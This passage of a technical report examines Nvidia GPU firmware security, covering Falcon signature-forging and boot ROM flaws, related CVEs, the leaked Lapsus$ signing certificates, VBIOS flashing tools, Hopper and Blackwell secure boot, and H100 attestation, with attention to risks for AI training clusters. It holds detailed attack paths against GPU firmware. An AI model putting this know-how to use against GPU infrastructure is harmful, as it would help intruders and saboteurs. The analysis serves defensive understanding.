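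They estimated that they spent 300 to 400 hours between them in February 2019, or up to ten weeks of full-time work for one person. This excludes their work in 2018, help from other researchers, and the years the envytools project had spent documenting the Falcon. Even so, it is far less than the months and millions that Kaspersky thought necessary for an implant in hard-disk firmware. Switchbrew also credits at least two other teams with finding the boot ROM flaw independently, so the discovery did not depend on these two people.

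A public-key check would have made the leftover values and the signing key useless to the attackers. The shared memory would still have been a problem, because an attacker who can interfere with a boot ROM while it runs may be able to make it skip any kind of check.

### Nvidia's security notice

Switchbrew dates the public disclosure of the forging method to August 2020 and of the boot ROM attack to January 2021. On February 9, 2021, Nvidia reserved numbers for the flaws in the CVE list, the standard public catalogue of security flaws. It published the entries on November 20, the day after hexkyz and SciresM published their full account. People who followed console hacking could have known about the forging method about 15 months before Nvidia listed it for its GPU customers.

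Three of the entries correspond closely to the Switch research: the CVE Program's *CVE-2021-23201* on forged microcode, the CVE Program's *CVE-2021-23217* on badly timed memory writes, and the CVE Program's *CVE-2021-23219* on access to protected information. Nvidia gave these details:

| Entry | What an attacker could do | Severity (out of 10) | GPUs affected | Tegra chips affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
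| CVE-2021-23201 | Generate valid microcode by exploiting a flawed signed program | 7.5 | Maxwell, Pascal, Volta, Turing | X1, X1+, TX2, Xavier |
| CVE-2021-23217 | Corrupt running code with a memory write at the right moment | 7.5 | Maxwell, GP100 | X1, X1+, TX2 |
| CVE-2021-23219 | Read protected information through a flawed signed program | 4.1 | Maxwell, except one chip | X1, X1+ |

Ampere is on none of the lists, which fits with its use of public-key signatures. Turing, the generation just before it, is on the first list. The X1+, the revised chip in later Switch consoles, fixed the USB bug in the boot processor but still had all three Falcon flaws.

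All three attacks require elevated privileges, in practice an administrator's. This requirement lowers the scores, though signed firmware is supposed to stop administrators too. Nvidia also warned that the effects of the two more serious flaws could extend to other components.

Nvidia classified the forging flaw as "Use of a Risky Cryptographic Primitive", in effect admitting that the design was wrong. It originally said only that a privileged user might be able to generate valid microcode. In February 2022, according to the change history at NVD, the US government's vulnerability database, Nvidia added that the attacker must first find and exploit a vulnerable program. NIST, which runs the database, then changed its rating of the attack's complexity from low to high, which lowers the severity score from 8.2 to 7.5 under the standard formula. The new wording is accurate, but the added requirement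 is easier to meet than it sounds if the chip accepts every program Nvidia has ever signed for it.

Nvidia and the researchers disagree about which chips have the boot ROM flaw. hexkyz and SciresM wrote that it affects every Falcon with the encryption unit and cannot be fixed. Nvidia's list of chips affected by the timed memory write goes no further than Maxwell and GP100, the chip in the P100 data-centre card. Nvidia's list is probably right, because the researchers describe results only from the Switch's chip, while Nvidia knows what it changed in later ones.

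### V100 servers still in use

The V100, Nvidia's Volta data-centre card, went on sale in 2017 and was used to train many of the large models of the following years. Nvidia's CUDA 13.0 programming tools no longer compile for Volta, but according to NVIDIA's *Navigating GPU Architecture Support*, the 580 series of drivers will support it until mid-2028.

Driver updates can't replace a signature check that is built into the chip. According to Nvidia, the V100 is vulnerable to forged microcode but not to the timed memory write. An attacker would need administrator rights and a flawed signed program for one of the V100's own controllers. The flawed loader that the Switch researchers used was made for Nintendo's console, so it wouldn't work on the V100. The V100's Volta architecture is also two generations newer than the Switch's GPU and may have some way to block old signed programs.

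The added risk is modest for a company that runs V100s on its own premises with a few trusted administrators, because forged firmware would mainly help hide an intruder who already has administrator rights.

Rented servers are a harder case because customers often get administrator rights. NVIDIA still lists the V100 and P100 as supported for passthrough, which gives a customer's virtual machine direct control of a physical GPU. A hostile customer might therefore have all the access that forging requires. Firmware that the driver loads should disappear when the GPU loses power, so a full power cycle between customers removes the simplest kind of implant. An implant that also got into the memory chip on the board could survive, although the Switch research didn't demonstrate that on a graphics card.

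The operator would have trouble finding out, because the V100 predates Nvidia's signed reports of GPU firmware. It would be sensible to keep valuable weights off any V100 that an untrusted person has administered. The same applies to the P100, which has both of the more serious flaws, and to the T4, a Turing card that shares the forging flaw. The T4 may remain a problem for longer, because CUDA 13.0 still supports Turing.

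## The mining limit, the stolen certificates and the VBIOS flashing tools, 2021 to 2023

Between 2021 and 2023 the press reported three more apparent failures of Nvidia's signing. A limit on cryptocurrency mining stopped working, thieves leaked signing certificates, and hobbyists released tools that could write almost any VBIOS to a card. Each case had a different cause. The Switch researchers had shown the Falcon accepting a forged signature, but nobody publicly showed a GPU doing so in any of these three cases.

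### The RTX 3060 mining limit

Nvidia launched the GeForce RTX 3060, an Ampere gaming card, in February 2021 and halved its speed at mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Miners were buying up graphics cards, and Nvidia wanted to leave more for gamers. The limit therefore had to hold against the card's owner, who controlled the computer and could install any software.

Nvidia was confident that the mining limit would hold. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Confirms GeForce RTX 3060 ETH Mining Limiter Was Accidentally Deactivated* quotes its spokesman Bryan Del Rizzo, who wrote on February 18 that the limit was "not just a driver thing" and described a "secure handshake" between the driver, the chip and the VBIOS.

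About a month later, Nvidia accidentally lifted the limit when it released a test driver, version 470.05, to developers and people testing early versions of Windows. Two hardware websites noticed that the RTX 3060 now mined at full speed. One of them, HardwareLuxx, measured 21.7 million hashes per second with the standard driver and 41 million with the new driver and the same VBIOS, according to HEXUS. Some miners reportedly also needed an unofficial VBIOS, but Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Cops to Uncapping Crypto Performance on RTX 3060* describes a test that worked without one.

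Nvidia withdrew the driver and explained that it "inadvertently included code used for internal development". By then other websites were offering copies.

Smith (2021) pointed out in *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle* that the card accepted the driver because it was genuine and signed by Nvidia. Every earlier driver for the RTX 3060 had contained the limit, so miners had no older version to go back to. This one had no expiry date, so they could keep using it indefinitely.

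Some of the protection remained in place. Early testers could lift the limit on only one card per computer, and a check on the width of the card's connection to the motherboard still worked. The driver was also for Windows, and large mining operations mostly used Linux.

The signature check worked correctly. It confirmed that the driver came from Nvidia unmodified, but it couldn't confirm that Nvidia had meant to release it. The failure was in Nvidia's release process, and in a design that let the driver, or firmware that came with it, control whether the limit applied. Nvidia's public statements don't explain the handshake in enough detail to tell which of the two controlled the limit.

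Rollback protection wouldn't have helped much either, because a miner with a working driver had good reason not to install an update that raised the minimum version.

### What Lapsus$ stole

Nvidia confirmed a break-in on February 23, 2022. A group calling itself Lapsus$ took credit and said it had copied about a terabyte of data. The group first asked for money, then demanded that Nvidia remove the mining limit, which by then covered all of its gaming GPUs, and finally demanded that Nvidia publish its driver source code by March 4.

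Nvidia acknowledged in a statement that the intruder had taken employee credentials and "some NVIDIA proprietary information" (quoted in Fox Business' *Nvidia employee credentials, company data leaked in cybersecurity incident*). According to Have I Been Pwned's *NVIDIA Data Breach*, the stolen data included more than 70,000 employee email addresses with password hashes, and other hackers later cracked many of the hashes.

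The first archive Lapsus$ published was 18.8 gigabytes and unpacked to more than 400,000 files, mostly source code. SemiAnalysis' *Nvidia Hacked* (2022) lists the source code of Nvidia's drivers, including those for data-centre GPUs, and configuration files for Hopper, which Nvidia had not yet launched. The group also claimed to hold a folder of hardware designs with "everything about falcon", according to PC Gamer's *Hacker group threatens to release bypass of Nvidia's hash rate limiter*.

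SemiAnalysis reported that the group had rebuilt the driver without the mining limit and offered it for $10, then for $1 million. PC Gamer, however, found no confirmation that the group was selling a working bypass.

### Windows keys and firmware keys

The archive contained two of Nvidia's code-signing certificates for Windows, documents in which VeriSign, a certificate authority, confirmed that a public key belonged to Nvidia. Certificates aren't secret, but the matching private keys are, and they must have leaked too, because new malware with Nvidia signatures appeared within days. ITPro's *Leaked Nvidia certificates used to sign malware bypassing Windows detection* (2022) lists among the signed malware Mimikatz, which steals Windows passwords; Cobalt Strike, a commercial intrusion kit that criminals often use; and several remote-control trojans.

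These keys are separate from the ones that protect the GPU's firmware:

| | Windows code-signing key | GPU firmware key (Ampere) |
|---|---|---|
| What it signs | Drivers and programs for the CPU | Programs for the GPU's controllers |
| What checks the signature | Windows | The GPU's boot ROM, or firmware that has already passed a check |
| Why the checker trusts it | A certificate authority vouches for it | Nvidia built the public key, or its hash, into the chip |
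| Expiry | On the date in the certificate | Normally none, since the chip has no reliable calendar |
| How to withdraw it | Microsoft blocks it through a Windows update | Through fuses, if the design allows it, or else with new hardware |

Windows could accept a program signed with the leaked keys as Nvidia's, even on a computer with no Nvidia hardware, but a GPU would reject firmware signed with the same keys.

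There is no public evidence that the leak included a GPU firmware key. The most direct account comes from a reader who examined the files and answered questions in the TechPowerUp forum, under AleksandarK's article *Hackers Threaten to Release NVIDIA GPU Drivers Code, Firmware*. The reader found release and debug versions of the firmware and a signing application, but doubted that the VBIOS keys were there and admitted not having looked too closely.

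That is weak evidence on its own. The hobbyists were still trying to get past the signature check in 2023, which also suggests they had no VBIOS key, since a key would have let them run modified firmware immediately. But Lapsus$ published only a small part of what it claimed to have, so a firmware key could have been in the rest.

### Why the expired certificates still worked

Both certificates had expired years before the theft. According to HotHardware's *Oh Great, Hackers Are Using Stolen NVIDIA Certificates To Sign Windows Malware*, one was valid from 2011 to 2014 and the other from 2015 to 2018.

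A certificate's expiry is supposed to prevent new signatures without invalidating old ones. A driver that Nvidia signed in 2013 should still load today, so Windows has to check when it was signed. Normally it uses a timestamp, a signed statement of the date from an independent service.

In 2016, Microsoft began requiring companies to submit new kernel drivers, which run with the operating system's full privileges, to Microsoft for signing. To keep older hardware working, it exempted some drivers, including those signed with a certificate issued before July 29, 2015. Both Nvidia certificates qualified, and the security researcher Bill Demirkapi told ITPro that Windows accepted signatures without a timestamp from such certificates. Malware signed in 2022 could therefore pass for an old Nvidia driver. Cisco Talos' *old certificate new signature* describes the exception as a loophole that let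 attackers forge the date of a signature.

Revoking a certificate is the obvious remedy, but it can also block genuine drivers that depend on it. Revocation also tends to come late because, according to Sophos' *signed driver malware moves up the software trust chain*, it happens only after somebody notices the abuse and alerts Microsoft. One of the leaked Nvidia certificates, since revoked, had already been used to sign a version of a malicious driver Sophos was studying.

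Microsoft dealt with the wider problem only in April 2026. According to its *The Windows Driver Policy*, since that month's security update Windows no longer trusts drivers from the old signing programme by default, except those on a list of reputable drivers. Windows first runs a trial phase in which it records forbidden drivers but still loads them. It starts blocking them after 100 hours of use and three restarts (two on servers) without a violation, and every violation resets the count. A malicious driver that loads regularly during the trial could therefore delay blocking, unless Microsoft has already revoked its certificate.

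### The flashing tools of 2023

On August 21, 2023, TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA BIOS Signature Lock Broken, vBIOS Modding and Crossflash Enabled* reported that two forum members had made tools, OMGVflash and NVflashk, that bypassed the VBIOS signature check on Nvidia cards up to Turing. On newer cards, including the RTX 4090, the tools could install a VBIOS made for a different card. Other outlets repeated the story, and Peddie, in *Flasher plays dangerously with Nvidia cards*, overstated it by saying that the signature bypass also worked on the RTX 4090.

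Hobbyists can install another card's VBIOS, which they call cross-flashing, without breaking a signature. Asus and MSI, for example, both sell cards with the same Nvidia chip but different power limits, and each card's VBIOS has a valid signature. If the Asus card has the higher limit, the owner of the MSI card can get that limit by installing the unmodified Asus image. Running a modified VBIOS is much harder, because the image would have to get past the signature check.

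Both tools are lightly altered copies of NVFlash, Nvidia's program for writing a VBIOS. Before NVFlash sends an image to the card, it compares the identification numbers of the chip and board with those in the image, and normally stops if they differ. This protects owners from installing the wrong firmware, but NVFlash runs on the CPU, so anyone who controls the computer can alter it.

The signature checks, both during flashing and at start-up, happen inside the GPU, so altering a program on the CPU doesn't affect them.

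NVflashk's author, Kefinator, explained in the forum thread *nvflashk* (2023) that he had wanted a VBIOS with a higher power limit for his RTX 4090, but NVFlash had refused it because the board number didn't match. He found that Nvidia had left an override for the mismatch in the program, and he switched it on permanently. He warned that the GPU might not start with the new image, and he didn't think his tool could install modified images yet.

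Another hobbyist had already used the technique in 2018, releasing a copy of NVFlash that ignored board numbers on Turing cards. The TechPowerUp editor btarunr wrote in *Patched NVFlash Allows RTX 20-series FE Cards to be Flashed* that the signature check still blocked modified images.

### What happened when people tried

The claims for OMGVflash went further. Its author, Veii, wrote in the readers' thread on *NVIDIA BIOS Signature Lock Broken* that owners had full access on Pascal and older cards, "half access" on Turing, and access only with signed images on Ampere and Ada. He also conceded that the Falcon had final control. A small group had tried cross-flashing on Volta, the V100's generation, and the Falcon had blocked it.

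Owners soon posted their own results, many of them in Veii's thread, which the forum now lists under Deleted member 218758, *(omg)vflash*.

| Card | What the owner tried to install | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MSI RTX 3080 (Ampere) | Unmodified VBIOS from an Asus card | Worked |
| Gigabyte RTX 4070 (Ada) | Unmodified VBIOS from a Gigabyte model with a higher power limit | Worked |
| RTX 2060 Super (Turing) | Unmodified VBIOS for a variant with a different chip number | Failed during writing |
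| Tesla P100 (Pascal, data centre) | VBIOS for a related Quadro card | Flashing program refused it because of mismatched numbers |
| GTX 1070 Ti (Pascal) | VBIOS with two letters changed in its start-up message | GPU's controller reported an invalid signature |
| GTX 1050 Ti (Pascal) | VBIOS with two bytes changed in an unsigned part | Worked |
| RTX 3080 (Ampere) | VBIOS with a newer display driver inserted | Refused as an invalid image |

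The GTX 1070 Ti is the clearest test because its owner had used OMGVflash. That altered program let the image through, so the error came from the microcode on the GPU. He found a workaround that changed a later error message, but the signature failure remained.

The owner of the GTX 1050 Ti read the VBIOS back after a restart and confirmed that the change was there, so the signatures on that card don't cover the whole image. Veii added that Pascal cards might also store an image with changes in a signed part, but that the Windows driver would then refuse to use the card. He wrote that newer generations no longer allowed such an image to be stored.

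Some of the other failures are ambiguous. The message on the RTX 3080 could have come from the flashing program rather than the chip. In the *(omg)vflash* thread, Veii at first blamed the Falcon for the failure on the RTX 2060 Super, but later thought his own tool was partly responsible for such failures.

The claim of a broken signature lock needed at least one clear success with a change to a signed part, and these threads don't contain one. A few forum posts can't prove, however, that nobody ever ran a modified VBIOS on a Turing card. About a week after the headline, Veii himself wrote that the first step was to create a file the Falcon would accept, and that signing it would come later. By March 2024 TechPowerUp had also changed its position. In *NVIDIA RTX 20-series and GTX 16-series "Turing" GPUs Get Resizable BAR Support*, btarunr wrote that signature checks made modifying the VBIOS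 of Turing cards "impossible for most users".

An OSnews reader had already explained this better in 2023. He said the tools removed a check in the update program, but the GPU still checked signatures when it started. He added that a real break would have let the nouveau developers write their own firmware again.

### Consequences for data-centre GPUs

Some effects that miners and overclockers put up with to make their cards run faster would be useful to a saboteur who wanted the cards in a training cluster to run badly without anyone noticing.

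The mining limit was a working example of vendor software that recognizes one kind of computation and slows it down. Mining is easy to recognize because it repeats the same calculation, and training is also fairly repetitive. Slowing a training run by a few per cent would be much easier than steering what the model learns.

Another accidental release could give an intruder a signed driver or firmware image with, say, error reporting switched off for internal tests. Here a cluster operator is in a better position than Nvidia was with the miners, who wanted to keep the faulty driver. The operator can keep a list of approved versions and refuse all others, even if Nvidia signed them. (This doesn't help an operator who suspects Nvidia itself.)

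The leaked Windows keys matter less to training clusters, because most of them run Linux, where Microsoft's driver rules don't apply. Malware with an Nvidia signature could still help an attacker take over an administrator's Windows laptop and reach the cluster from there.

The stolen source code is probably the more lasting problem, because somebody looking for a flaw in signed firmware no longer has to reverse-engineer all of it. The reader who examined the leak expected nouveau's developers to avoid the code, since using it would legally taint their work. The leak therefore helps attackers more than the people who would report flaws to Nvidia. Lapsus$ announced its theft and made demands, but a government that stole a firmware key would more likely keep quiet and use it.

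The checks in NVFlash don't protect against an intruder with administrator rights, who can remove them just as Kefinator did. The intruder could then try to install a VBIOS with a valid signature but unsuitable power, voltage or fan settings. Kefinator said that cards often report their power use inaccurately after cross-flashing. This is a nuisance for gamers but a bigger problem for data centres, which use such readings to find failing hardware.

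It is unclear how well this would work on data-centre cards. The flashing program stopped the attempt on the P100 in the table, so the log doesn't show whether the chip would also have refused the image. Data-centre cards also come in fewer variants, which gives an attacker less choice. Operators can make the attack harder by disabling updates sent over the server's ordinary connection to the GPU, where the card has that option. They can also compare VBIOS versions across the cluster, since a different version should be easy to spot among thousands of identical GPUs.

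## Secure boot on Hopper and Blackwell

Nvidia redesigned its start-up checks for Hopper, the data-centre generation it launched in 2022, and kept most of the new design for Blackwell, the next generation. On Ampere, the driver has to run a series of signed programs on several controllers in the right order. On Hopper, the driver sends one request to a security processor inside the GPU, and that processor starts the rest of the sequence.

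### The FSP and the chip outside the GPU

That processor, the Foundation Security Processor (FSP), starts from its boot ROM as soon as the GPU gets power, without waiting for the server's CPU. By the time the driver loads, the FSP has finished its own secure boot and can accept commands, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot*.

On some boards, Microchip's CEC1736 starts before the FSP. It is a small controller outside the GPU that serves as an external root of trust, much as the CEC1712 did on some Ampere boards. The CEC1736 checks the FSP's firmware, and then the FSP's boot ROM checks the same firmware. The GSP starts after the FSP, and SEC2 starts last. This order comes from answers in a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, *Are the On-Die Root of Trust and SEC2 security microcontroller physically the same thing?* Gu and colleagues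 attribute the answers to an Nvidia engineer.

A participant in the thread asked why Nvidia needed the external chip. The engineer replied that the chip controls the board's flash memory and any updates to it, so it made sense for the same chip to read and check the contents. The chip can also send a signed report about itself and the flash over the management connection, without going through the server's operating system.

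Checking the firmware twice should help if one boot ROM has a flaw like the one in the Falcon. An attacker who got the FSP to accept a modified image would still have to get that image past the CEC1736. The second check would help less against a stolen signing key, unless the two chips accept different keys. Nvidia hasn't published whether they do.

The engineer considered the external CEC1736 chip the more fundamental root of trust because it starts first. The Linux kernel documentation describes only the FSP, as the GPU's internal root of trust. Both descriptions can be right, since a board without a CEC1736 has only the FSP. A buyer would need to find out whether a server's board has the external chip.

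### The chain-of-trust message

The FSP's firmware is stored on the board, but the GSP's firmware still comes from the server's disk along with the driver. Gu and colleagues, who studied an H100, and the kernel developers describe the rest of the start-up as follows:

1. The driver takes two programs from its firmware files: a small one called the FMC, and GSP-RM. It puts both in ordinary server memory, which an attacker in control of the host can change.
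2. When the FSP has finished its own start-up, the driver sends it a "chain of trust" message. This contains the address of the FMC, a SHA-384 hash, a 3,072-bit RSA public key and a signature. It also gives the position of a reserved region in the GPU's memory and the address of the GSP's start-up settings.
3. The FSP copies the FMC, verifies its signature and starts it if the signature is valid.
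4. The FMC sets aside GPU memory, copies GSP-RM into it and verifies that program in turn.
5. The FMC starts GSP-RM, and the FSP returns a success or error code to the driver.

The FSP and the FMC copy each program before checking it, so a hostile host can't swap the program in server memory after the check and before it starts. The Falcon blocked outside access to its memory for the same reason. The FSP's code is closed, so Gu and colleagues inferred the order of events inside the GPU from the driver's code, Nvidia's patents and other observations.

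The driver computes some of the values in the message at each boot, so Nvidia's signature on the FMC can't cover them. The FSP and the FMC must therefore treat memory locations and sizes as untrusted. On the Switch, attackers took over a signed loader using only an unauthenticated length value.

In the new sequence, the driver no longer has to extract FWSEC from the VBIOS to set up the reserved region, and it no longer needs Booter. An attacker therefore has fewer privileged programs to search for flaws.

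### Why a public key in the message proves nothing by itself

The driver supplies both the signature and the public key for checking it. If the FSP accepted any key, the check would be worthless. An attacker could write a malicious program *M*, generate a new key pair and calculate

*h* = H(*M*) and *s* = Sign(*attacker's private key*, *h*).

The attacker would then send *h*, *s* and their own public key to the FSP. Verify(*attacker's public key*, *h*, *s*) would return yes, because the signature and the key match. This would establish only that whoever signed the program had some private key.

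The chip also has to compare the public key with something the attacker can't change, such as a value in its fuses or boot ROM:

H(*public key received*) = *hash stored in the chip*.

Chip designers often store a hash of the public key instead of the key itself because the hash takes up less space. A SHA-384 hash is 48 bytes long, while the modulus of a 3,072-bit RSA key is 384 bytes. The chip must also calculate the program's hash itself, since an attacker could otherwise send a malicious program with the hash of a genuine one.

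The open driver doesn't show how the FSP makes the comparison. In January 2026 the Nvidia engineer John Hubbard proposed code for sending the message from nova-core, a new open driver for Linux. In Hubbard's *add FSP Chain of Trust boot* (2026), the driver copies the hash, key and signature into the message and waits for the FSP's reply, without comparing the key with a list of accepted keys.

This is not a flaw in the driver, because an attacker with administrator rights could remove any check made there. But it leaves the decision about which keys to accept entirely to closed parts of the GPU. The Linux kernel documentation describes the FSP as verifying the signature "against the provided public key and hash", which, taken literally, is the inadequate check.

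The FSP almost certainly rejects firmware signed with keys other than Nvidia's. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that the GPU runs only firmware signed by Nvidia. Anyone with an H100 and the open driver could also easily test whether the FSP accepts other keys, and nobody appears to have reported that it does in the four years since Hopper's launch.

### Disagreements about names and duties

Gu and colleagues expand FMC as "First Mutable Code", while the kernel documentation expands it as "Falcon Microcontroller". "First Mutable Code" is more plausible because the FMC is a signed program, not a piece of hardware, and it is the first program on the GSP that Nvidia can change after manufacture. The GSP in these GPUs also uses RISC-V, an open processor design, instead of Nvidia's own Falcon design.

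Hubbard's code also doesn't make clear which processor runs the FMC. One comment describes the FSP as running it, but the function that starts it is named after the GSP. The GSP is the better guess, because the FMC ends by handing that processor over to GSP-RM.

The disagreement over security duties is harder to settle. Gu and colleagues found that a 2023 Nvidia talk described the FSP as switching on confidential computing and producing attestation reports. Nvidia's patents assign both jobs to SEC2. The engineer in the forum thread said that an isolated part of the GSP's firmware signs attestation messages, which makes the GSP a third candidate for the attestation work.

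Gu and colleagues argue that the choice between the FSP and SEC2 makes no difference to security, because both are inside the GPU's trusted boundary. That is true for an attacker outside the boundary. But if someone found a flaw in one of these processors, customers would want to know whether an attacker could use it to forge attestation reports.

SEC2 may have a larger role in start-up on Blackwell than on Hopper. Gu and colleagues concluded from Nvidia's driver code that SEC2 can also start the GSP on Blackwell, much as the FSP does. They tested only H100s, so this conclusion rests on the code alone. However, the kernel documentation, which covers both generations, states that SEC2 is not involved. Perhaps Blackwell supports both methods and the open driver uses only the FSP.

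Hubbard's code shows two smaller changes. Hopper uses version 1 of the chain-of-trust message and Blackwell uses version 2. On Blackwell, the driver also leaves the position and size of the write-protected memory region blank, because the FSP gets them from other sources. If those sources are inside the GPU, a hostile driver has two fewer values to tamper with.

### Changing settings without changing firmware

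A GPU's behaviour also depends on settings, some of which an administrator can change without installing new firmware. On Hopper and Blackwell, software reads and changes these settings through the FSP, using a protocol named Product Reconfiguration Control. The kernel documentation's examples include settings for memory error correction, confidential computing, links between GPUs, and sharing a GPU among virtual machines.

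Each setting has an active value, which applies now, and a persistent value, which is stored in the board's InfoROM memory and applies from the next start. The documentation doesn't specify who may change a setting or what authorization the FSP requires. Gu and colleagues assume that their attacker can reach the GPU's configuration through Nvidia's administration tools or the server's baseboard management controller.

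An intruder could switch off error correction without forging a signature. The GPU would start normally with genuine firmware, but memory errors would go uncorrected during training. Operators can detect this by comparing the settings across a cluster, as they do with firmware versions. A difference between a GPU's active and persistent values would also reveal a change due to take effect at the next restart.

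### Limits on going back to older firmware

Nvidia sells many of its data-centre GPUs on HGX boards, often eight to a board, and numbers firmware releases for the whole board. For customers using confidential computing, Nvidia's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* states that downgrading from HGX Hopper firmware 1.8.0 or later to 1.7.1 or earlier "is not supported".

That wording leaves open whether the hardware blocks the downgrade. An attacker couldn't install the older firmware if Nvidia raised the minimum version set in the chip's fuses, but could if Nvidia has only stopped helping customers who downgrade.

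The cut-off matches the fix for a VBIOS flaw that Nvidia disclosed in September 2025, which affected HGX Hopper firmware up to and including 1.7.1. Retiring those versions would be a sensible response, but Nvidia doesn't link the limit to the flaw, and the reason could be ordinary compatibility. Nvidia's ConnectX-8 network adapter has a similar limit. It can't go back to firmware older than 40.45.1020, and Nvidia lists that restriction among changes that affect compatibility or end support for features.

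Customers sometimes have good reasons to avoid a particular firmware version. The same compatibility page advises against version 1.6.0 for one confidential mode because the GPU might disappear from the server's internal connection during start-up.

### Flaws that Nvidia has published

Since 2024, Nvidia has disclosed two flaws in the VBIOS of Hopper and Blackwell GPUs and several in other controllers on the same boards. None of the descriptions mentions a forged signature or a GPU running unsigned firmware.

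| Entry | Date | Affected part | Access needed | Possible effect | Severity (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-0141 | March 2025 | VBIOS on eight-GPU Hopper boards | A tenant's access to the GPU | Denial of service | 6.8 |
| CVE-2024-0114 | March 2025 | Management controller on the same boards | Administrator of the server's baseboard management controller | Running code, reading or altering data | 8.1 |
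| CVE-2025-23301 | September 2025 | VBIOS on Hopper (up to 1.7.1) and Blackwell (up to 1.2.0) boards | Local access with low privileges | Unsafe debug access, denial of service | 4.2 |
| CVE-2025-23337 | September 2025 | Management controller on GB200, GB300 and B300 (Blackwell) boards | Administrator of the server's baseboard management controller | Running code, reading or altering data | 6.7 |
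| CVE-2025-33242 | March 2026 | CX8 microcontroller on B300 boards | Network access with high privileges | Denial of service, altering data | 5.9 |

NVIDIA announced the first two together on March 4, 2025. NVD's *CVE-2024-0141 Detail* (2025) describes a tenant, such as a cloud customer, writing to an "unsupported registry" (probably a hardware register) and leaving the GPU in a bad state. OpenCVE's *CVE-2024-0141* (2025) lists high privileges as a requirement, and customers often have these inside their own virtual machines. A hostile customer could use this flaw to disable a rented GPU, but it isn't described as a way to install firmware.

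The debug flaw is more directly relevant to secure boot. Engineers use debug access to inspect a chip's internals, and manufacturers normally restrict it before sale because it can bypass other protections. According to CIRCL's *FKIE_CVE-2025-23301* (2025), a misconfigured VBIOS could let an attacker set an unsafe level of debug access. The VBIOS was presumably genuine and correctly signed, so a signature check would not have detected the misconfiguration.

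Nvidia rated this flaw as hard to exploit, with no effect on confidentiality and little on integrity. The low score suggests other protections remained in place, though the public description is too short to confirm this. Vulners' *CVE-2025-23301* (2025) dates Nvidia's bulletin to September 2. The bulletin also covered a flaw in the LS10, the switch chip that connects the GPUs on a board, which GCVE describes in nearly the same words.

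The two flaws in the GPU board's management controller have the most serious potential effects. OpenCVE's *CVE-2024-0114* (2025) describes the one on Hopper boards, and Mondoo's *CVE-2025-23337* describes the one on Blackwell boards. In both cases, an administrator of the baseboard management controller, which manages the whole server, could also become an administrator of the GPU board's controller. NVIDIA disclosed the Blackwell flaw in its *Security Bulletin* (2025) on September 16, 2025, about six months after the Hopper one.

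An intruder who had taken over the server's management controller could use such a flaw to get closer to the GPUs. The FSP would still check the signature on any firmware sent to it, but the intruder might be able to interfere with updates or with the readings that operators rely on.

The B300 flaw is in a controller labelled CX8, probably for ConnectX-8, not in the GPU itself. According to Lutra Security's *CVE-2025-33242* (2026), the flaw affects versions up to 1.0 and is hard to exploit. NVIDIA directs customers to version 1.4 in its *Security Bulletin* (2026). NVD's *CVE-2025-33242 Detail* refers to unsupported "registries", as does the description of the Hopper VBIOS flaw.

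A more worrying flaw was found in DGX Spark, a desktop computer with a Blackwell-generation GPU. The UAE Cyber Security Council rated it critical and warned that privileged users could reach protected areas of the chip and possibly run code there. The flaw is in a component called SROOT, which may be part of the machine's root of trust. Nvidia doesn't describe it as affecting data-centre GPUs.

This short list may not include every flaw in GPU firmware. GSP-RM ships with the driver, so Nvidia would probably report GSP-RM flaws in driver bulletins. Vulners lists two driver bulletins for the first half of 2026. Nvidia also describes most firmware flaws in a sentence or two, and outsiders can't examine the closed code.

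### Which routes are harder than before

Altering an image that the driver loads is probably harder than on Ampere, because the attacker has fewer signed programs to work with and the driver sends the FSP a single message instead of carrying out a long series of steps.

Rewriting the board's flash is harder on boards with a CEC1736, an external chip that authenticates the flash contents before the GPU uses them. This check should also catch changes made with equipment attached directly to the memory chip. On Ampere, it was unclear how much of the VBIOS the signatures covered, and it is unclear from the forum answers whether the CEC1736 checks every byte, including settings. A genuine VBIOS made for a different board might also pass, unless the chip checks that the image belongs to the board it is on.

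Exploiting a flaw in signed firmware has become only somewhat harder. Gu and colleagues tried to read about 4.2 million register positions on an H100 from the host. In ordinary mode, about 8% returned a non-zero value. With confidential computing on, a hardware firewall hid nearly all of these, and only 1,042 positions still returned a non-zero value. They didn't test which registers the host could write to, and Nvidia hasn't published what the exposed registers do.

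The firewall also leaves GSP-RM with many types of driver command to handle. Gu and colleagues decoded 1,588 of them, and an attacker who controls the driver could look for a bug in how GSP-RM handles any of them.

Rollback is harder only if the hardware enforces Nvidia's limits. Abuse of the signing key is about as dangerous as before.

Protection against physical attacks has improved least. Tampering with the flash is harder, but probing inside the chip package remains outside the threat model. Secure boot also can't detect that somebody has replaced one genuine GPU with another, because both would pass every check.

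## Attestation of a single H100

A customer who rents an H100 can't see whether secure boot worked, because the cloud company controls the server and most of the tools that report on the GPU. Attestation lets the customer check the GPU's firmware before sending any data to the GPU.

The customer's software runs in a confidential virtual machine (CVM), whose memory the CPU encrypts and isolates from the rest of the server. The driver inside the CVM first agrees on encryption keys with the GPU using SPDM, an industry protocol that lets devices prove their identity and report measurements. The verifier then requests the GPU's certificates and attestation report, and accepts or rejects them.

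Much of the public detail about this exchange comes from a study that Gu and colleagues at IBM Research and Ohio State University presented at the MLSys conference in 2026. They modified Nvidia's open-source driver and attestation tools to capture the certificates and reports that passed through them.

### Two keys and five certificates

Each H100 has its own device identity key in its fuses. Nvidia issues a certificate showing that the matching public key belongs to a genuine Nvidia GPU.

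The GPU signs its reports with a second key, the attestation key, which it derives during start-up:

*attestation key* = Derive(*fused secret*, *firmware measurements*)

The measurements are hashes, so changing a measured program changes the key. An altered image therefore can't sign reports with the genuine firmware's key, even on the same chip. The Falcon used a similar method to give each signed program its own private keys.

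The GPU uses the device identity key to sign a certificate for the attestation key. The verifier gets this certificate and the device identity certificate from the GPU. The driver supplies three more, which Gu and colleagues call the provisioner, model and root certificates. The five certificates form a chain from the attestation key up to Nvidia.

The root certificate is self-signed, so a compromised driver could supply a forged root and a complete chain beneath it. The verifier therefore discards the root certificate the driver supplies and uses its own copy.

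The chain also suggests that the GSP signs the reports, rather than SEC2 or the FSP, because the device identity certificate corresponds to the GSP's boot ROM. Nvidia's own sources conflict on this point. The certificate is probably better evidence than Nvidia's patents and talks, because it comes from a working H100.

### From the nonce to the result

NVIDIA runs three online services for attestation. One checks reports, one supplies reference files, and one confirms whether Nvidia has revoked a certificate. A verifier inside the customer's CVM uses the last two and works roughly like this:

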